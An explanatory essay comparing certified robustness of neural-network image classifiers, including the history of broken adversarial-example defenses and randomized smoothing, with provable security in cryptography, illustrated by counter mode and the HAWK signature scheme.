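# Certified robustness of neural networks compared with provable security in cryptography

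## Adversarial examples, broken defenses and the comparison with early cryptography

Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model's output for a given input stays the same under every change to that input up to a stated size. Researchers began training neural networks with such guarantees around 2017, after several years in which less formal protections kept failing. They soon compared this work with cryptography, where designers of encryption and signature schemes normally prove that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving some well-studied mathematical problem. This practice is called provable security. The comparison is attractive because cryptography also went through a long period in which new schemes kept getting broken, and came out of it.

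### Small changes that fool a classifier

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel per colour channel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. It gives each possible label a score and predicts the label with the highest score. Researchers test on the same few public datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle at 32 by 32 pixels in three channels, or 3,072 numbers each. ImageNet has a thousand labels and is much closer to real photography. Networks usually receive its pictures at 224 by 224 pixels in three channels, or 150,528 numbers each.

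An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Two research groups, around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, described the effect in 2013. The standard networks used as baselines in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) correctly classified 99.3% of unaltered images from MNIST, 95% from CIFAR-10 and 78% from ImageNet. The accuracy of the same kind of network can fall to nearly zero on adversarial examples. In a popular demonstration, which Carlini (2018) used in a talk, a classifier names dog breeds sensibly and then labels a dog "guacamole" with 99.99% confidence.

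The literature mostly uses two measures of how slightly an input has changed. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest amount by which it moves any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common test on CIFAR-10 allows an ℓ∞ change of 0.031, or about 8 steps on a brightness scale of 256, which a person will hardly notice. When every coordinate changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 norm grows with the size of the picture. A change of 0.031 in every coordinate has an ℓ2 norm of 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.7, for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 12 for an ImageNet picture. A perturbation radius, the largest input change that a guarantee covers, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the size of the input.

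Finding an adversarial example is an optimization problem, and the tools used to train the network also work for it. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. In the standard method, projected gradient descent, the attacker starts at a random point within the allowed radius and computes the gradient, which is how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The attacker then takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves the result back inside the radius if it has left, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. An attack assumes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. In the usual "white-box" model, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, may change the input up to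 the radius, and wants any wrong label.

### Defenses that did not last

Researchers have proposed many defenses, and others have broken most of those they examined closely. By 2017 Carlini and David Wagner had evaded ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. In the best-known evaluation, published the next year, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what the three researchers named obfuscated gradients: the defense made the gradient that attackers follow unreliable but left the network about as vulnerable as before. The researchers circumvented six of the seven completely and one partially, each under the threat model its designers had chosen.

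Thermometer encoding shows how this happens. The defense replaces each pixel value with ten bits, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers reasoned that networks respond too linearly to their inputs and that coarse steps would fix this. But a step function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is almost always zero and gradient descent cannot make progress. The attack runs the encoding normally in the forward pass but uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. On CIFAR-10, at the usual radius of 0.031, it reduced accuracy to 0% for the encoding used alone.

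The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The better known, from Aleksander Mądry's group, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031. Even with this defense, an attacker could cause or exploit an error on more than half of the test images. In a 2019 USENIX Security talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini counted seven defenses as broken, two as correct and four as out of scope. Two of the four out-of-scope defenses came with proofs.

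Defenses kept failing even as the field gained experience in evaluating them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the newer defenses they selected from the leading conferences. They cut each defense's accuracy well below the published figure, and in most cases to that of an undefended model. In 2017 almost nobody tested a defense against an adaptive attack, which is one designed for that particular defense. By 2020 nearly everybody did, but the tests were too weak. Researchers often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defense without asking what their own defense required. The successful attacks used known techniques, carefully adapted to each defense.

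Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all thirteen is not an estimate of how often published defenses fail. They did report on every defense they initially selected, though, and the designers conceded that the attacks worked in every case but one, where they did not reply. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, an essay written alongside the paper, Carlini (2020) admitted to having expected the answer to be "undeniably" but found that defenses were failing in the same way as before. Carlini partly blames incentives. Someone who has spent six months building a defense gains nothing by breaking it, and conferences that each received between fifty and a hundred such submissions did not have enough reviewers who could break the defenses themselves.

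Athalye and colleagues describe an asymmetry that underlies this whole record: an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists, which experiments cannot do. Empirical robustness, meaning accuracy under the strongest attacks tried so far, is only an upper bound on true robustness, and the next attack may lower it.

### Proofs as a way out of the cycle

"Can we somehow end this arms race?" asked Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. Their complaint about adversarial training was that it works from the wrong side. An attack finds some bad input, not necessarily the worst one, so a network trained against it minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and training may steer toward exactly the places where that bound is poor. They proposed to compute an upper bound instead. Take the margin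 by which a wrong label beats the right one. For any attack within the radius,

margin under that attack ≤ margin under the best possible attack ≤ computed bound.

Nobody can calculate the middle term efficiently except for small networks. But if the bound on the right is below zero for every wrong label, no attack within the radius succeeds, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The bound then gives a certificate, which is a proof that a model's prediction is the same for every input within a given radius of a given input. A model's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate at that radius.

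The first results were modest in scale. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer on MNIST. It made 4.2% errors on clean digits, and the certificate guaranteed that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. At about the same time, *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) used a deeper convolutional network to lower the guaranteed error bound to 5.8% under the same perturbation limit. Wong and Kolter also had in mind the ICLR defenses, several of which had been broken before the conference finished reviewing them. They regarded any defense without a guarantee against an attacker who fully knows the classifier as a form of "security through obscurity", the old mistake of relying on the attacker's ignorance.

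A certificate can understate a network's robustness but not overstate it, whereas experiments tend to overstate it. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, a follow-up by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, re-examined the network with the 35% guarantee. A strong attack caused errors on 15% of the digits, and a tighter method of calculation left only 20% uncertified. The network's true worst-case error was therefore between 15% and 20%, and much of the original 35% came from slack in the proof.

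The certificate covers every attack in a family, here all changes of at most 0.1 per pixel to a picture of a digit. Within that family, the cycle of defense and attack stops. Carlini (2021), in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, listed certified defenses and adversarial training as the two ideas that attacks had not broken. But the family can be too small to include every imperceptible change. In its summary of existing defenses, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) states that the radii certified by randomized smoothing, a method that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, are typically smaller than the size of an imperceptible change. It concludes that no existing defense satisfactorily combines scale, proof and practical robustness.

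### Which decade of cryptography?

The comparison with cryptography developed over a series of talks by David Evans, a security researcher at the University of Virginia. In *Lessons from the Last 3000 Years of Adversarial Examples*, given in Shenzhen on 15 May 2018, he used a small table to compare cryptography, system security and adversarial machine learning by how often attacks succeed, what threat models researchers use and what proofs they expect. The table listed proofs as "required" in cryptography, "common" in system security and "rare!" in machine learning. Nine days later, in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018), Evans changed "rare!" to "making progress?", and in December, in *Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy?*, he changed it to "making progress!". By then, however, he had also changed the entry under threat models to "artificially limited adversary"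 and noted that verification worked only for tiny models.

In the 2019 USENIX talk, Carlini discussed the column of success rates. After reviewing the broken defenses, he went back to 1997 and asked, "Are we crypto in the 90's?" He answered "maybe not" for two reasons, the first of which was the success rates in the table.

| Field | Attack success rate of a secure system | Rate at which it counts as broken |
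|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| System security | 2⁻³² | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ | 2⁰ |

Carlini was still showing the table in 2025, in a guest lecture at Harvard. Cakar, a student who wrote up the lecture, records comparisons for its rows. Both cryptographic figures correspond to the heat death of the universe. A secure computer system fails about as often as someone wins the lottery on their birthday, and a broken one about as often as a drive to work ends in a crash. A secure machine-learning model fails about as often as a coin comes up heads. Carlini added that a cryptographer could not support a scheme by saying that a few people on Twitter had tried for some hours to break it and failed, and that evaluations in machine learning are roughly at that level.

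The rows measure slightly different things. The cryptographic figure is about the chance of guessing a 128-bit key in one try, whereas the machine learning figure is closer to the share of test pictures on which an attacker succeeds, and it depends on the radius. It is a fair rounding of the 47% accuracy that adversarial training kept on CIFAR-10. The right-hand column is still a useful comparison, because cryptographers call a cipher broken when an attack does twice as well as it should, long before the attack is practical, while in machine learning the best defenses only halve the attacker's success rate compared with no defense.

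The second reason is a set of pictures showing an original image and altered versions of it, each at an ℓ2 distance of 75. Carlini's slides include no argument with them. The point is probably that equal distances can look very unequal to a person, so the norm is a poor measure of what a defender cares about. Evans had made a similar complaint the year before, calling the distance limit a "very unnatural" restriction on the adversary. This reading would also explain why Carlini concluded that the field is "crypto pre-Shannon". Claude Shannon gave secrecy a mathematical definition in the 1940s. Before that, people could break and fix ciphers, but they had no agreed definition of a perfect one. Evans (2019), in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, borrowed the phrase and asked whether researchers can develop threat models for machine learning as precise as those of cryptography, and then prove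 strong notions of security for them.

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, an essay from May 2020 that he reposted in 2023, the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier compares machine learning security to cryptography in the 1990s. He recalls that attacks on cryptography also came easily then and defenses also fell soon after publication, until "the science settled down" as people came to understand how attack and defense interact. He expects machine learning to follow the same course, but he limits the comparison because he thinks machine learning is nowhere near as mathematically sound. He also expects most attackers to bypass the mathematics. For example, instead of crafting a turtle that the system takes for a gun, an attacker could break into the computer and swap the two labels.

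Later evidence fits Carlini's dating better than Schneier's. In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compared the field with symmetric-key cryptography, which took less than six years to arrive at AES. He called AES, today's standard cipher, "basically perfect". After more than six years of work, machine learning researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. Schneier set no deadline for the field to settle, so slow progress alone doesn't prove him wrong. But cryptographers in the 1990s already had formal definitions of security to work from. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had defined what it means for encryption to hide a message in the previous decade, and cryptographers could use proofs based on such definitions to distinguish sound designs from those that had survived by luck.

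Certificates are the closest thing machine learning has to cryptography's security proofs. In the same 2022 talk, Carlini named certified robustness on ImageNet as the result that had most surprised him, so the technique has long since moved beyond handwritten digits. Whether certificates play the same role in machine learning that security proofs came to play in cryptography depends on what each kind of proof establishes and what it applies to.

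## What a security proof in cryptography establishes

Almost every security proof in cryptography is conditional. It shows that if a certain computational problem is hard, then no attacker with stated powers can win a stated game against the scheme, except with a small stated probability. Cryptographers prove this with a reduction, an algorithm that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a solution of the underlying problem. Experts believe that no efficient algorithm solves the problem, but they have no proof, so this belief is called a hardness assumption.

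### Secrecy without an assumption

One old cipher does not need the "if". In the one-time pad, sender and receiver share a random string of bits as long as the message. The sender combines each message bit with the matching key bit by exclusive-or (written ⊕), which gives 0 when the two bits agree and 1 when they differ. The receiver repeats the operation to recover the message. Shannon proved in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that the resulting ciphertext carries no information about the message. Suppose an eavesdropper sees an n-bit ciphertext c. For every possible message m, exactly one key, m ⊕ c, would have produced c, and each key had the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ. It follows that

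P(message = m, given ciphertext c) = P(message = m).

The eavesdropper knows as much about the content as before, even with unlimited computing power.

Perfect secrecy is difficult in practice because of the key it requires. Shannon also proved that there must be at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so a one-gigabyte film needs a one-gigabyte key, delivered secretly in advance. Using the key twice is unsafe, because an eavesdropper who takes the exclusive-or of the two ciphertexts cancels the key and obtains the exclusive-or of the two messages.

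Modern ciphers encrypt the same film with a 16-byte key. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key, and usually only one would yield a sensible film. Secrecy therefore depends on the attacker having limited time, so cryptographers call it computational security. A proof that no efficient attack on such a cipher exists would also prove P ≠ NP, the central conjecture of complexity theory, so cryptographers start from an assumption instead.

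### Security as a game

Defining what a cipher should hide is difficult, because an attacker who learns only the first letter of a message, or only that two messages are the same, has still learned something. Goldwasser and Micali solved this problem in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984) with a definition called semantic security. A cipher is semantically secure if an efficient attacker who knows only a message's length can compute any property of the message almost as well as one who also has the ciphertext.

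Most proofs use an equivalent game in which the attacker chooses two messages of equal length. A challenger flips a coin to pick one, encrypts it and gives the attacker the ciphertext. The attacker then guesses which message was encrypted. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is defined as the probability of winning minus one half. The scheme is secure if every attacker in the allowed class has a negligible advantage.

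This definition ruled out some existing designs. In public-key encryption anyone can encrypt, so if a message always produces the same ciphertext, the attacker can encrypt both candidates and compare the results with the ciphertext it was given. The textbook version of RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, does not meet the definition for this reason, even if factoring large numbers is hard. To meet it, a public-key scheme has to use fresh randomness each time it encrypts.

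The class of attackers limits what they can do but not how they do it, so a proof also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. In the usual setting for ciphers, attackers may have any inputs they like encrypted under the unknown key, many times (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Cryptographers make these powers generous on purpose. Signature schemes, which let anyone holding a public key check that the owner of the private key approved a message, have a game of their own. In the version used in *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), the attacker may request signatures on q_s messages, evaluate a hash function q_h times and run for time t. The attacker wins by producing any valid pair of message and signature that the signer did not supply. The scheme meets the definition if no such attacker wins with probability above ε.

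### A worked example: counter mode

A block cipher such as AES takes a key and turns each block of 128 bits into another block of 128 bits, reversibly. For a fixed key it is a permutation, a reshuffling of all 2¹²⁸ possible blocks. Counter mode uses the cipher to encrypt long messages. The sender enciphers a series of counter values, never using one twice, and combines the outputs with the message:

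ciphertext block i = message block i ⊕ E_K(counter i),

where E_K is the cipher under key K. The result resembles a one-time pad whose pad comes from a short key.

The assumption is that nobody without the key can tell the cipher from a random permutation. Mihir Bellare, Anand Desai, Eron Jokipii and Phillip Rogaway, in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (1997), proved that counter mode is secure under this assumption and quantified the guarantee. Suppose that attacker A wins the guessing game against counter mode with probability ½ + ε. The reduction uses A to build an attacker B on the cipher itself. B can send blocks to a sealed box and has to decide whether it contains the cipher under a random key or a random permutation.

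1. B runs A and receives A's two messages.
2. B flips a coin to choose one of them and encrypts it in counter mode, using the box to produce the pad.
3. B gives A the ciphertext, and A guesses which message it contains.
4. B answers "cipher" if A guessed correctly and "random" if not.

If the box contains the cipher, A is playing the real game and guesses correctly with probability ½ + ε. If the box instead returns a fresh random block for every new input, the pad is a true one-time pad, and by Shannon's argument A is right exactly half the time. B is therefore more likely to answer "cipher" when the box contains the cipher, by a margin of ε. B thus turns A's attack on the encryption into an attack on the cipher, and needs hardly more time than A.

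One correction remains. A permutation never gives the same output for two different inputs, while fresh random blocks occasionally coincide. Among q blocks there are about q²/2 pairs, and each pair coincides with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so the discrepancy adds at most q²/2¹²⁹:

A's advantage ≤ B's advantage against the cipher + q²/2¹²⁹.

After 2⁴⁰ blocks, or about 17.6 terabytes, the extra term is 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁹ = 2⁻⁴⁹, roughly one in 560 trillion. The other term depends on the assumption about AES. If no attack on AES is much better than guessing keys, an attacker who can try 2⁸⁰ keys has an advantage of about 2⁻⁴⁸. The evidence that no such attack exists is a quarter-century of failed attempts to find one. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model improved the best attack on a weakened AES with 7 of its 10 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs, far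 more than anyone could collect, and it does not work against the full cipher.

The extra term reflects a real weakness. An attacker can offer the challenger a choice between a long run of zeros and a random message of the same length. The encrypted zeros are the pad itself, which never repeats a block, whereas the encrypted random message probably contains a repeat after around 2⁶⁴ blocks, when the term reaches ½ and the guarantee is useless. For older ciphers with 64-bit blocks, this happens after only 2³² blocks, or 34 gigabytes. In 2016, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent demonstrated that such repeats, in a different mode of encryption, let an attacker recover login cookies from long web sessions. Engineers can therefore use the proof to decide how much data they may encrypt before changing the key.

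### Why a longer key helps the defender

Each additional key bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. AES runs 14 rounds with a 256-bit key and 10 with a 128-bit key, so the longer key takes the user about 40% more work per block but makes a search through all the keys take 2¹²⁸ times as long. Key length is an example of a security parameter, a number the designer raises to make attacks harder. In the general theory, the honest user's work may grow at most polynomially in this parameter, while the success of any polynomial-time attacker must shrink faster than one over any polynomial.

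The same effect appears in HAWK, a public-key signature scheme. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, for signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. Moving from HAWK-512 to the larger HAWK-1024 enlarges the public key from 1,024 to 2,440 bytes and the signature from 555 to 1,221 bytes, and roughly doubles the time to check a signature. The designers estimated that the number of elementary operations needed to recover the private key rises from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2²⁸⁸. When the attacker's work grows this much faster than the user's, designers can compensate for faster computers, and for moderately better attacks, by choosing a larger parameter.

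### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began a long series of critical papers in 2004 with *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. They thought the phrase implied much more than the theorems established.

Koblitz and Menezes also criticized loose reductions, in which B succeeds much less often than A. The reduction for counter mode is tight, since B succeeds about as often as A. But in an early proof for a common kind of RSA signature, a forger who succeeds with probability ε yields an algorithm that solves the RSA problem with probability only about ε/q, where q is the number of times the forger evaluates the hash function. A forger can do this on its own computers, perhaps 2⁶⁰ times. To rule out forgeries that take fewer than 2¹²⁸ operations, the designer would have to assume that solving the RSA problem takes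 about 2¹⁸⁸ operations, and choose a much longer key. Koblitz and Menezes complained that people usually cited the proof and kept the short key. In 2000, Jean-Sébastien Coron had reduced the loss from a factor of q to roughly the number of signatures the victim issues, which is far smaller but still not negligible.

Proofs can also be wrong. Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, in 1994, and standards bodies adopted it partly because it had a security proof. In 2001 Victor Shoup found that the proof did not establish the claimed protection against attackers who can obtain decryptions of other ciphertexts. Other cryptographers soon repaired the proof for RSA, with a looser reduction, and OAEP remained in use.

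A correct proof may still use the wrong definition of security. The standard game for signatures does not rule out an attacker who creates a new key pair under which somebody else's signature also verifies, and then claims to have signed the message. Koblitz and Menezes discussed this case in *Another Look at Security Definitions*. Cryptographers have since defined further properties to exclude such attacks, and HAWK's designers report that their scheme has all but one of them. HAWK satisfies a weaker version of the remaining property, because other researchers had shown that no scheme whose signatures are sufficiently random can meet the original definition.

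Oded Goldreich replied sharply in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), arguing that the critique misunderstood the theory and that rigorous definitions and analysis are the core of the modern field. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory in *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007), and asked both theorists and practitioners to think harder about what a security theorem means for an application. The two camps did not really disagree about the logic. Koblitz and Menezes were right that the word "proof" can distract from the numbers, but explicit bounds like the one for counter mode already addressed that problem. The OAEP episode also partly supports the use of proofs, since Shoup could find the gap only because there was a written argument to check. A designer who relies on intuition alone can make the same mistake without giving reviewers an argument to examine.

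### What the game leaves out

An attacker in these games sees only inputs and outputs, but a real device also takes time, draws power and gives off radiation. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that the time a device spends on private-key operations can reveal the key. Such side channels do not contradict any theorem, because the attacker in the game cannot observe them.

HAWK's designers made the running time of every function independent of secret data, but Bos and colleagues report that other researchers still carried out power-analysis attacks on the part of the reference implementation that generates random numbers for signatures. Those researchers also found low-overhead countermeasures that stopped these attacks, but did not prove them secure. The security game also does not cover ordinary programming mistakes. Before it attacked any algorithm, Claude Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities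 in several major cryptographic libraries, all caused by implementation errors.

### How HAWK's assumption failed

HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, made up of all points with whole-number coordinates. The private key is a matrix B that describes this grid, and the public key, Q = B*B (B* is the conjugate transpose of B), records only the lengths of B's columns and the angles between them. Recovering a working private key from Q means solving a case of the module lattice isomorphism problem, which had little history in cryptography before HAWK.

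The security proof concerned a different problem, the "one-more shortest vector problem", in which the attacker receives a supply of short vectors from the lattice and has to find another. Fehr and Huang's *On the Quantum Security of HAWK* reduced forgery to this problem, treating the hash function as a perfectly random one that even a quantum attacker can only query. The theorem is valid, but it offered less protection than the paper's title suggests.

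HAWK's security proof originally reduced forgery to the problem of finding a new short vector in a lattice, given other short vectors. In 2024 Luo and colleagues showed that this problem is easy, because anyone can use the public key to compute a symmetry of the lattice that converts a given short vector into a new one. HAWK's designers then redefined the problem to exclude vectors found this way, and calculated that the loss in their reduction hardly changed.

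The corrected problem is also easy at the sizes HAWK uses, and the specification states that the instance its parameters imply "can be efficiently solved". Avoiding this would have required larger keys, which the designers decided against. The original 2022 paper, *Hawk*, had already acknowledged "more aggressive choices" than its reduction called for. An easy instance does not by itself give a forgery, because the reduction works in only one direction. But it means the theorem did not rule out any forgery at the proposed key sizes. The designers openly acknowledged this. They used the reduction as evidence for the general design and chose the parameters based on experiments with known attacks. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of slides on the episode, says that HAWK's proofs grew more rigorous while "the concrete hardness foundation became less clean".

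Specialists had identified where HAWK might be weak. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, proved that knowing a further symmetry of the lattice would roughly halve the bits of security against key recovery, although they did not know how to find one. In May 2026 NIST named HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a main challenge for the next round, according to a message in the mailing-list thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

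Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, working with a theoretical computer scientist who was not an expert on lattices. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis) describes the method. The entries of HAWK's matrices come from a number system built on a root of unity ζ. Earlier attacks had used only one symmetry of that system, complex conjugation. The new attack uses another, τ, which replaces ζ with −ζ. If B is the private key, the matrix B⁻¹τ(B) measures how B changes under τ. Although this matrix depends on the secret, it is a shortest vector of a lattice that anyone can compute from the public key, and this lattice has half as many dimensions as the original. Finding the matrix, and then the key, requires solving shortest-vector problems in at most 257 dimensions for HAWK-512, where the designers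 had expected an attack to need 452.

| Cost of recovering the key (operations) | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' estimate | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2²⁸⁸ |
| Upper bound from the new reduction | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2¹⁸² |
| Heuristic estimate for the new attack | 2⁸⁰·⁸ | 2¹⁴⁶·⁵ |

The attack nearly halves the exponent in the heuristic estimates, which use the designers' own methods, and in this sense it halved HAWK's effective key strength. Straznickas and Weis also ran the full attack against HAWK-256, a deliberately small version that the designers had published as a target, and recovered keys within a few hours on one server. Their result is itself a reduction, but it helps the attacker because it turns key recovery into a smaller problem that existing algorithms can handle.

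The attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the intended security. But doing so would remove most of HAWK's main advantage, its small, fast signatures. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers helped to verify the attack. Other candidates have fared worse. An attack that took an hour on a laptop completely broke SIKE, an earlier candidate for post-quantum encryption.

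### Further findings in late 2026

A result from November affects how much security a designer gains by raising the security parameter. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's statement *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm for the kind of structured lattice behind several NIST standards. With the number of components fixed, its running time grows as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each component. Doubling n squares the work of an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps, but if the attack takes n^(log₂ n) steps, going from n = 1,024 to n = 2,048 raises the work only from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹. These round figures leave out large constants and illustrate only the growth. Enlarging such a lattice would thus add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

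This algorithm, as it stands, does not threaten the deployed standards. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to run it against the smallest versions. The encryption and signature standards it examined also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organizations that use these standards to do nothing for now, though he wants cryptographers to reassess the key strengths. CIRG also mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Others have already used the refutation to build slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, and these attacks run on ordinary computers.

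On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but they moved up the replacement of their own older cryptography to the first half of 2027.

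*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince told organizations to assume that the warning covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. If he is right, the existing proofs for those schemes are still mathematically valid, but the problems they reduce an attack to are easier than their users assumed.

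## Randomized smoothing and why its certified radius shrinks in high dimensions

Certificates for neural networks do not assume that any mathematical problem is hard. The best-known kind comes from randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote among the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. The proof assumes nothing about the network's size or design, so randomized smoothing could certify ImageNet classifiers in 2019, when other certificates still worked only for small networks.

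Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues introduced the method that year and trained the first certified ImageNet classifier. They took their inequalities from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect a published statistic. In smoothing, the noise similarly limits how much a small change to the picture can affect the vote. Their formula understated the true radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the best possible formula for Gaussian noise. Later work, including *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), still builds on it.

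### The algorithm

Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each coordinate of the picture, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g gives a picture the label that f would most often give to its noisy copies. Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

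1. Make 100 noisy copies of the picture, run f on each, and take the most common label, A, as the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them f labels A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p_A on A's true share of the vote, using a method that overestimates the share at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If p_A is above ½, return label A with a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

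The fresh copies in step 2 matter because a label that won a small poll probably had some luck in it, and the same votes would then exaggerate its support. The certified radius, in the ℓ2 norm, is

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) ≈ 3.09. In practice the algorithm assumes the worst, that all the remaining votes go to a single rival. Then p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

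Suppose σ = 0.5 and f gives label A to about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies. The lower bound p_A is then 0.9, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. Within this radius, an attacker could change a single coordinate by 0.64, which is a large change to a tiny part of the picture. If the attacker instead changes all 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet picture equally, each can move by only 0.64/√150,528 ≈ 0.00165, or about 0.4/255. This is less than half a brightness step, whereas the common ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10 allows 8 steps. An ordinary image file cannot store a change of 0.4 steps, and moving every coordinate by one step gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.5, more than twice the certified radius.

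### Why a small change cannot overturn the vote

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. When an attacker adds a change δ to the picture x, the noisy copies are centred on x + δ instead of x. The certificate uses only one fact about f, its vote share at x, so it must hold for every classifier with that share, including the one that loses the most votes when the centre moves.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved an equivalent problem in 1933: how best to decide which of two distributions produced a sample, given a fixed rate of false alarms. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best test sets a threshold on the ratio of the sample's likelihoods under the two distributions. The classifier most vulnerable to δ is the best test for telling the original cloud from the shifted one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction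 of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with label A on the near side. To give A a share of p_A, this boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.

What remains is a problem in one dimension. As the cloud moves toward the boundary, A's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a change of length 0.5 can reduce A's share from 90% to 61% at worst, and it takes a length of 0.64 to reach 50%. With more labels the attacker can also raise the runner-up's share, to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Setting the two expressions equal gives the general formula.

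Cohen and colleagues also proved that no formula using only the vote shares can certify a larger radius, because for any change longer than r, some classifier with the same shares would give a different answer. If f has a flat boundary, r is exactly the distance from the input to that boundary.

With σ = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet picture has a typical length of 0.5 × 388 = 194, about 300 times the certified radius. The radius is so much smaller because almost all of the noise is perpendicular to any particular δ, and only the part along δ helps hide the attacker's change. That part has a typical size of σ, however many pixels the picture has.

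### Samples and false certificates

Even a perfect vote has a limited radius. A label with true share p wins n votes out of n with probability pⁿ, so after a unanimous vote one can say with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000 this bound is 0.99993, and the radius is

σΦ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8σ.

No picture can have a larger certified radius with 100,000 votes, even if f gives every input the same label and the true radius is infinite. Raising the cap requires many more votes because the tails of the bell curve are so thin. Certifying 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous votes, and certifying 5σ takes about 24 million.

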